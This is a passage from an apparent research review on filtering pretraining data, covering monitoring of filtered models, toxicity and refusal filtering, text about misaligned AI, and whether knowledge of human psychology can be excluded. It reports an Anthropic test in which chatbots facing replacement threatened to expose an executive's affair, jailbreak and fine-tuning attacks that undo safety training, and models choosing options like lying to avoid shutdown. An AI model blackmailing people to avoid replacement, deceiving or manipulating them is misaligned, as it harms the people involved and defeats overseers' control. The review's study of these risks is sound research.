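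### Would a filtered model be easier to monitor?

Supporters of filtering reply to several of these objections that a filtered model is easier to monitor. A model that already knows a subject can give a dangerous answer at once to a question that looks innocent, while a model that doesn't know it has to search for information or work the problem out in writing, and the developer can watch it do so. Rathi and Radford argue that advanced filtered models would need to reason at length about forbidden tasks. Classifiers that check for misuse would then have much more text to examine, which should make them harder to fool.

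This argument is most convincing for search, because the developer can log each query, scan the pages that come back and block some of them. If a user pastes in a document instead, a classifier can scan that too.

Monitoring does not help with open-weight models, since people run those on their own computers, where nobody is watching. It also fails for anything the model inferred during training. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, models identified hidden cities without writing down any reasoning, and used what they had inferred to answer other questions. The researchers see this as a problem for monitoring, because the knowledge never appears explicitly in the training text and need not appear in the output.

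Nobody seems to have measured how much easier filtering makes a monitor's job. The models Rathi and Radford trained were too small to reason through difficult tasks in writing, so their argument is a prediction. One could test it by giving search tools to a filtered and an unfiltered model, then comparing how many dangerous requests the same monitor catches in each model's transcripts.

### Could filtering weaken in very large models?

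So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses, or from a few examples a search tool adds to its prompt.

The amount of missed text could be large. Suppose a developer pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of them are about a forbidden subject, and the filter misses 1% of those:

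10 trillion × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100 million tokens.

The fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues made two passes through about 150 million different tokens. The text that filtering missed is too much to dismiss, though it would probably teach a model less than the attack did, because it would be spread thinly through pretraining and would not consist of papers that experts had selected.

However, Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so more medical text must have slipped through the filter. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened anyway, because the unfiltered models gained more from the extra medical text than the filtered ones gained from the extra leaks. For the trend to reverse, large models would have to become much better at learning from rare examples while gaining little from thousands more of them. That could happen if the unfiltered model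 had already learned nearly everything the subject's text could teach it.

GPT-4's better results at inference and the slow progress at Python of models trained on old text fit the conjecture, but neither experiment tested filtering at different sizes. The largest models in the studies that did had about 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for measurements beyond 7 billion. If they are right to worry, the first sign would be a compute slowdown that stops growing as models get larger.

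## Does filtering work on tendencies as it does on knowledge?

Most filtering experiments so far have tried to keep facts and skills out of a model, but developers also worry about tendencies, such as insulting people, going along with harmful requests or deceiving users. Developers were filtering abusive text out of pretraining data years before anyone tried filtering out virology, and the results have been less encouraging than those for knowledge. Filtering makes a model less abusive at first, but it can also make the model worse at recognising abuse and harder to correct later.

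### Toxic text

Researchers call text toxic if it is insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each page with an automatic toxicity classifier and removed pages above a threshold that varied between models. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and the resulting model was 52% less toxic than an unfiltered one on prompts meant to provoke toxic answers.

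The same model was worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The average drop was only 5%, but scores fell by about 7 and 9 points on two sets of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The smaller training set can't fully explain this, because a filter for writing quality that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved recognition. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on data from a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of pages and raised toxic output by 16%. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers favour recognition during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards.

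In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text makes that later correction easier. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in shares of up to 25%. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which finds directions in a model's activations that separate toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes.

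The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
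| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic after every treatment, although the difference was less than two points after fine-tuning on example answers. Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the C4 model, and did far less damage. Once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

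Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, with length 1. If the entanglement is 0.8, pushing the activations one unit along vᵢ also moves them 0.8 units along some other concept's direction, which the developer did not want to change. In a tiny model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the team added examples of it. A model that has read little toxic text may therefore have no clean direction to steer along.

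This small experiment added posts from one extreme forum to clean text. A developer deciding whether to filter ordinary web pages would be dealing with much less toxic text. The team also attacked the steered models with 200 automatically tuned jailbreaks, which worked 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the other. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked at harmful requests more broadly. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then trained all the models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which the models refused almost every harmful request. To test how well this lasted, the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered text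 complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text rated 0.

The team then added other kinds of text to the safe selection, one after another:

- With moderately harmful documents rewritten to explain the harm, compliance fell to 33.6%.
- With dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, it fell to 25.1%.
- With essays on why such requests are wrong, it fell to 20.0%.

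Maini and colleagues infer that a model that never sees unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But keeping only the safest text also removed a lot of harmless material, and a five-point gap between two small models is modest. The improvements from the added text are larger and more convincing.

### A proposed explanation

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering on biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Knowledge of virology is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove those documents. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to try to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues do not say where tendencies come from, but a natural extension of their idea is that tendencies come from almost every kind of text.

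Some older evidence supports this extension. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on a collection of 22 sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Books contained the most toxic text, but removing them reduced toxic output by only about 6%, and no other group made a larger difference.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on data filtered for harmful text and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. On average, the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one, unlike their own models filtered for biological threats. The filtered model was also much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. These results fit the hypothesis, but the two experiments also differed in model size, filter and later training, so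 the kind of thing being filtered may not explain the different results.

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, so filtering can affect tendencies. The hypothesis therefore has to be about whether that effect lasts once someone trains the model further.

Another possible explanation is that recognising abuse is a capability, which filtering out toxic text weakens, just as filtering out medical text weakens diagnosis. A model that recognises abuse poorly is harder to train to avoid it. If this is the main problem, teaching a filtered model to recognise harmful text before its safety training should fix it. If tendencies come from all of the training data, this teaching would help less, because a little fine-tuning could still bring the behaviour back.

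A matched experiment could refute the hypothesis, but none of these teams ran one. Researchers would train two models of the same size, one on data with a subject filtered out and the other on data with a behaviour filtered out, then count how many tokens of fine-tuning it takes to restore each. If the behaviour took as long to restore as the subject, the distinction between knowledge and tendencies would not explain much.

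### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

If a model has to understand something to refuse it, filtering out medical text should make it harder to train a model to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this on their largest models, which could already hold a conversation. They fine-tuned each one to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both. They repeated the fine-tuning three times with different random seeds.

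The result depended on how they had filtered the text:

- After token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- After loss masking, which lets the model read medical words without learning to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests.
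- After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the refusal task is easier than it looks because the model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it has not. Judging toxicity is harder because most toxic sentences consist of common words and are toxic because of how those words are combined. The refusal task's reliance on unfamiliar words may also explain why document filtering did badly. Document filtering left a good deal of medical text in the training data, so medical words were no longer reliably unfamiliar.

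They checked this account by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the larger filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on an unfiltered model. They did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed together. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while attempting those about the brain.

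If the model refuses whatever is unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions on subjects that were rare in its training data. The experiment did not test for this side effect, and its ordinary requests probably included few such questions.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Many people have written about AI systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then behave that way itself when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining*. Misalignment here means acting against what the developers or users want, for example by lying to avoid being shut down.

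They used the same model design and amount of text as O'Brien's team. They filtered the pretraining text by removing documents that matched a list of terms about AI or about hostile machines and other non-human minds, about 9% of the total. For other models, they left the text unfiltered and added invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI behaved well in one set of these documents and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of the training text.

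The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The invented documents covered the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, but the team wrote none for the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before and after identical post-training with example answers and DPO.

| Change to the pretraining text | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
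|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 39.0% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 12.8% |

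Adding good examples reduced misalignment much more than removing text did, and a larger share of the reduction lasted through post-training. On the article questions, filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points before post-training and by 4.1 points afterwards, so about 30% of the benefit remained. Good examples lowered it by 35.5 points before and 21.7 points after, so about 61% remained. Combining the two brought little further benefit. After post-training, the combination did slightly worse than good examples alone, though it did slightly better with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

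This was only roughly a comparison between adding good examples and deleting bad ones. The filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not. The good examples often described an AI that considered the misaligned option and rejected it, so those models were still trained on descriptions of bad behaviour. In this respect the good examples resemble the rewritten documents in *Safety Pretraining*.

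Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining was less misaligned after post-training than the model with no changes, much as the 4chan model became easier to correct. When the bad examples were added only at the end of pretraining, the model stayed more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the first model's misalignment had already begun to fall during the last stage of pretraining, while it was still training on bad examples, and they have no clear explanation for that.

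The results give mixed support to the hypothesis about tendencies. Documents on a single theme, making up 1% of the text, changed the model's choices by more than 35 points, so a tendency can come from a small part of the text. But the model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the aligned option about 70% of the time on the article questions, a preference it presumably learned from text about people.

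A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% suggests a weak preference more than a bad one. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The good examples may have worked partly because they closely resembled the test, since fiction about kind AI characters had much less effect. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and they did not prevent a known problem in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave in general.

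Ordinary training may also achieve much the same result. OLMo 3, a public model of similar size whose post-training recipe the team had partly copied, chose the misaligned option on 15.2% of the article questions, compared with 13.2% for the model given good examples throughout pretraining. OLMo 3's developers had trained it on far more text and added a stage of reinforcement learning, so good examples in pretraining may matter less for a model that gets that much training.

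## Why human psychology is hard to exclude from text

Text about people probably teaches a model some of its good behaviour, but it can also teach the model how to deceive or manipulate them, and a few authors have proposed keeping such knowledge out of AI systems. It is much harder to filter out than virology, because people wrote nearly all of the training text and much of it is about them.

### Two proposals to keep it out

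In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, advise caution about AI designs that rely on human models. A human model is a representation, inside an AI system, of what people prefer or how they think and act. Kumar and Garrabrant were thinking about future systems as capable as people at most intellectual work, and they want researchers to develop designs that don't rely on such models.

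Their first worry is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers review the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about engineers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what engineers approve of, the plan may look good for that reason alone. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that half of all plans are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones:

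- If reviewers also approve 20% of the bad plans, then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82% of approved plans are good.
- If the AI has learned to make bad plans attractive, and reviewers approve 80% of them, the share falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that leaving out human models would only reduce the problem, because engineers who reject bad plans and then debug the system also select, though more slowly, for plans that get past them.

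They also worry more about bugs in a system whose objective refers to human preferences than in one that works on an abstract puzzle, because a single flipped sign could make the first system seek what people most want to avoid. A system that can predict people's reactions is also close to being able to manipulate them. Their last two concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, or it might act on goals of its own, though they think human models make the second only slightly more likely.

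The other proposal is a law forbidding developers to train models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues for it in the *Noema* essay *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. The ban would cover findings such as loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) and anchoring (the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it). Developers would have to document what they excluded and disclose a random sample of their training data, and governments could pay hackers to find banned material in finished models. The law could include exceptions for medicine, public health and education.

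Skladany makes the usual case for filtering, that a developer can't anticipate every way around a safeguard. The essay opens with an Anthropic test that gave chatbots access to a company executive's emails. The emails showed that the chatbots were about to be replaced and that the executive was having an affair, and the chatbots often threatened to reveal the affair.

A model trained without behavioural economics would still learn from almost any shelf of novels that someone hiding an affair will want to keep it hidden. Skladany partly concedes this, writing that an AI might discover our weaknesses from the ways we communicate with each other, but treats it as a future possibility that doesn't excuse developers from acting now.

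Kumar and Garrabrant's broader proposal drew a different objection on the forum where they posted it: avoiding human models sacrifices too much performance. One reader argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours a system might choose, so 20 bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. A useful assistant needs a great many bits, and a system that has them and interprets them correctly already understands people well. General rules such as "disturb the world as little as possible" supply only a few. A developer could accept a less useful system, but this would help only if nobody else built the more useful kind.

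Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged much of this. They did not know how to turn a vague request into an exact specification without modelling the person who made it, and they noted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. They suggested, among other things, training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Protein language models are useful without learning about people, but only for narrow tasks, while general assistants learn from human text.

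### Why predicting text teaches psychology

In the sentence "Anna read her sister's message twice, put the phone face down and said she was fine", a model using grammar alone would have to spread its probability for the last word over hundreds of adjectives. If it also infers that Anna is upset, and has learned that upset people often deny it, it can give "fine" a much higher probability. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the loss on the word from 2.3 to 0.7. Training on trillions of tokens therefore favours whatever the model can learn about beliefs, wishes and feelings.

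Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same argument with a story completed by a pretrained Claude model. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to represent what Linda doesn't know and what David wants.

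The methods that found biology papers would not find the story of Linda and David, which contains no technical terms. The word list made by O'Brien and colleagues relied on terms concentrated in threat-related papers, but words about minds, such as "want", "afraid" and "pretend", appear in every kind of writing. A filter could recognise psychology textbooks, but these contain only a small part of what there is to learn. Novels, reviews, quarrels and advice columns show what thousands of jealous people did, which is much closer to what a model has to predict than a textbook's definition of jealousy. It would also be hard to identify the psychological tokens in David's reference letter.

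Even if someone solved the labelling problem, a model trained without the labelled text would be bad at understanding requests, because understanding what a person wants takes the same knowledge as exploiting them. If a user asks an assistant to make a message to an ex-partner "sound less desperate", the assistant has to estimate how the ex-partner will read each version, a skill that a con artist also needs. Virology can also serve good and bad purposes, but most chatbot users never ask about it, whereas nearly every request requires the model to guess what the user means.

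There is some evidence for this overlap. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) tested 48 open models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, and on pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this must come from larger models being better in general, but theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did.

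Post-training would also put back much of what a filter removed. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with that model. The second model is nearly the same as Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a system that accurately predicts human approval. An assistant trained this way can learn that people like agreement and praise even if it has never read about flattery. Liu, Gong and colleagues surveyed 175 papers in *The Mind in the Machine* and found researchers drawing on psychology at every stage of building a language model. Some designed reward functions that allow for the biases of the people giving feedback, and others fitted reward functions to the values of individual users. To exclude psychology thoroughly, a developer would have to give up all of these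 methods too.

### How much text is at stake

No one seems to have measured how much of the web teaches psychology, but a rough estimate is possible. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label web pages by topic and format, with 24 categories of each, and trained small classifiers to apply the labels to 200 billion tokens. Psychology is not one of the topics. The closest, "Social Life", covers family, friends, relationships and community and makes up 4.8% of the text.

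That figure is a reasonable lower limit. For a higher one, it makes more sense to count formats in which people mostly write about themselves or each other, or talk to each other.

| Format | Share of the web text |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| Essays, profiles, memoirs and similar nonfiction | 6.6% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% |
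| User reviews | 1.9% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| Total | 46.0% |

News articles would add another 9 points. The estimate could be well off in either direction, because it includes blogs about camera lenses, which contain little about people, and omits court judgments, which may contain a lot. But 46% is more than five times the 8.42% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed with their biology word list. The ratio is approximate because their figure counts documents and this one counts text. Removing those blogs and forums would also remove much of the web's information about cooking, software and law.

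Developers already remove some of this text for other reasons. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for their educational value, reduces "Social Life" from 4.8% to 1.3% and comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. But it keeps more essays and profiles, and the eight formats in the table still make up about 39% of the remaining text.

Skladany's ban would remove far less text. All academic writing makes up only 2.7% of the web text, and behavioural economics and neuroscience are a small part of that. News stories and popular articles about the same findings would add to the amount removed, but probably not enough to matter to a developer.

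Filtering out pages whose topic is relationships or research on the mind would be practical, but it is unclear whether this would keep a model from learning human psychology. Wettig and colleagues were looking for the best mix of web text for general ability, and their results include an accidental test of this. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each, in different mixes, and evaluated them on tests including Social IQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

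| How the team chose the text | Share of "Social Life" | Social IQa score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8% | 49.9% |
| Topics weighted to suit MMLU | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Topics weighted to suit a common-sense test | 6.1% | 47.6% |
| Topics weighted to suit both | 5.1% | 47.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9% |
| Another quality filter | 4.4% | 50.7% |

Cutting the "Social Life" text from about 1.4 billion tokens to perhaps 30 million lowered the score by 1.1 points. The model with the most text on the topic scored lowest. Differences this small may be noise, and the mixes also changed the amount of text on many other topics. The mix with almost no "Social Life" still included plenty of politics, crime, health and entertainment, and the model presumably learned about people from those. A model this small has also learned little about people to begin with, and a larger one's score might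 have dropped more. Still, a biology filter that changed a biology exam score this little would not be considered a success.

Developers would have more control if they wrote the training text from scratch, but in practice those who do this include psychology. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained largely on text that other models had generated, and lists theory of mind among the kinds of everyday knowledge that the text was meant to teach. Children's stories, also a popular source for very small models, are mostly about characters who want something. A synthetic corpus without people is possible for mathematics or code, but it's hard to see how a model could learn ordinary conversation from one.

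### What models have learned about people

This problem matters mainly if language models have learned a lot about people, which researchers usually check with tests that psychologists designed for children. In one test, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. To pass, a model has to say that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam believes it contains chocolate.

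Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman's reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), showed that small changes could make them fail, such as making the bag in one test transparent. Other critics suspected that the models had seen the tests in their training text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dispute, Kosinski answered this suspicion by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. The review also partly excuses the models' trouble with the transparent bag because they have only read about transparent things.

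Language models still have trouble with harder theory-of-mind tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored just above chance, and another on which strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Reasoning also makes performance on these tasks more robust, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

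*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) tested open-weight models, found that they did worse as the tasks got harder, and concluded that they lacked the abilities needed for manipulation or scheming. That conclusion seems too strong, because the chatbots in Anthropic's test found the right threat to make, and a system, like a salesperson, can influence people without being able to track who knows what in a complicated story.

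A more direct measure is how well a model predicts what people actually do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than psychologists' specialised theories did. Because Centaur was fine-tuned on such choices, its accuracy doesn't show how much of the skill came from web text. The study does point to another problem for filtering, because the records of choices are public and anyone with the weights of a filtered model could train it on them.

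Marks and colleagues go further and suggest that models of people are what an assistant is made of. On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They cite several findings in support:

- Features that are active when a model reads about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people also make the assistant behave in those ways when researchers turn them up.
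- A direction in a model's activations that separates the assistant from other characters exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrowly harmful examples made it misbehave in general, largely through a feature that is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

If this is right, a developer who removed a model's knowledge of people would also remove what the assistant is built from. Marks and colleagues don't claim the account is complete. They also warn that researchers may recognise features carried over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Even a weaker version of the account would make excluding psychology unattractive to companies that sell assistants.

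### Does psychological knowledge make AI persuasive?

AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Skladany's proposal assumes that this kind of influence comes from knowing how human minds go wrong.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes AI models persuasive. In the study, 19 language models talked with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions in the prompt added up to 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person mattered less. The methods that worked did so largely by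 getting the model to find and use a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the techniques that increased persuasion systematically increased the share of false claims.

If models change people's minds mainly by producing many plausible facts, then a model trained without behavioural economics, such as work on loss aversion, would probably persuade about as well as one trained with it. A developer could not filter out the facts without ruining the model. The drop in accuracy looks more like a tendency than a piece of knowledge, and it appeared after pretraining, when developers rewarded models for persuading or instructed them to persuade.

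But choosing which facts to mention takes some sense of what the other person will find convincing, so persuasion may still depend partly on psychology. Political opinions are also only one thing a chatbot might try to influence. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking, or a fraudster's chatbot that builds trust over weeks, probably depends more on reading emotions than on supplying facts. A study of political conversations can't show how much these chatbots rely on reading emotions.

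### Switching social reasoning off

Because filtering seems to have such large drawbacks, a developer might hope to suppress a finished model's understanding of people instead. The closest anyone has come is in research on how models work, where two teams disabled the parts of a network that seemed to matter for theory of mind and then checked what other abilities this damaged.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how much each weight affected a model's answers on theory-of-mind tasks. They then overwrote the sensitive weights with an average value, except those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. This changed at most 0.005% of the weights. In the table, the first two score columns show average percentages over eight kinds of story, and the last two show percentages for one of the eight, the standard false-belief story about the mislabelled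 bag.

| Model | All stories, before | All stories, after | False belief, before | False belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 | 51.7 | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 | 38.1 | 18.5 | 54.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

The evidence that theory of mind depends on a tiny, removable set of weights is weaker than it first appears. Two of the altered models became better at the false-belief story. Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead did worse on stories in which the person opens the bag and sees what is inside, where its score fell from 41% to 17%. That looks more like careless reading than a loss of theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism that most of these models use to keep track of word order. The altered models had trouble repeating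 a passage they had just read, and most did worse on MMLU. Jamba, which doesn't use that mechanism, was hardly affected. The team also reported results from whichever setting hurt theory of mind most, which makes the effect look larger than a developer should expect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a method from brain research. They gave 20 models pairs of similar stories. In each pair, only one story required reasoning about a mind. For example, one story involves a man's outdated belief, as he looks for his keys where he left them, unaware that someone has moved them. The matching story involves an outdated printed bus timetable. They then found the units, up to 1% of the total, whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, and set them to zero.

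This lowered scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to understand what speakers mean. In the models the team checked further, it did similar harm to entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which box. Scores on grammar and on judging whether one sentence follows from another did not clearly drop, but the measurements were too uncertain to show that these abilities were harmed less than the others.

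The effect was also not very specific to the chosen units. Disabling them lowered performance on the team's statistical scale by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics. Disabling an equal number of units that had barely responded to the difference between the stories caused most of the same decline, with gaps of only 0.06 for theory of mind and 0.07 for pragmatics. The team tried eight ways of choosing units, and only three harmed these abilities more than the control did.

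Neither team was trying to build a safeguard, and neither fine-tuned its altered models to test how quickly the ability would return. A method designed for suppression might separate social reasoning more cleanly. Removable modules, such as those in GRAM, seem unlikely to work, because a module for psychology would have to be active on roughly half of the training text and would end up holding much of the model's general ability.

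A related tendency, claiming to be conscious or to have feelings, has been easier to separate. Developers often train models not to make such claims. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that this training does not damage theory of mind, even though the two are connected in people. It did make the models less willing to attribute minds to other non-human things. Jailbreaking reversed this change and brought the models' answers closer to those of people, so the training had hidden the tendency without removing it. Hiding it may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private.

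### Narrower targets

Even if developers can't filter out psychology as a whole, they may be able to filter out some parts of it, such as manuals of manipulation. These include scripts for romance fraud, guides to high-pressure selling and instructions for recruiting people into cults. They are rare, they have a recognisable style, and few users would miss them. A filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built could probably find most of them. Removing them might not make a model less manipulative, though, because they mostly describe techniques that novels and news reports already show.

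No published experiment seems to have tested this, perhaps partly because it would be expensive. Giving a model a biology exam takes minutes, while measuring persuasion takes conversations with thousands of people. The models that researchers can afford to pretrain twice may also be too weak to persuade anyone.

A version of Skladany's ban would be easier to test because the models already exist. Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931, decades before psychologists described loss aversion, anchoring and framing effects. Its training data therefore contains almost nothing about these effects, apart from any later text that leaked in, but it does include plenty of novels, sermons and advertisements. Testing how well this model and the team's models trained on the modern web persuade people, or predict choices in the experiments used for Centaur, would give a first indication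 of how much the research literature adds. The comparison would need to account for the old-text models being weaker in other ways.

Data about named individuals is the other obvious candidate for exclusion because it comes in distinct records, as in the privacy cases in early unlearning research. The tests on TOFU's invented authors suggest that prompts could still recover such facts after unlearning, so filtering out names and personal details before training should work better. However, it might not prevent much manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added relatively little to their persuasiveness. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the emails revealing the affair were given to the chatbots during the test, so filtering the training data would not have removed them.

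A developer could also leave the knowledge in the model and look for signs that the model is using it. Marks and colleagues describe research in which an "evil" direction in a model's activations broke down into smaller features, including one for psychological manipulation. Anthropic already monitors a chosen set of such traits, including deception, when it audits a model before release. Monitoring for manipulation this way requires a model that has learned what manipulation is, so it would work less well the more successfully a filter had kept that knowledge out.
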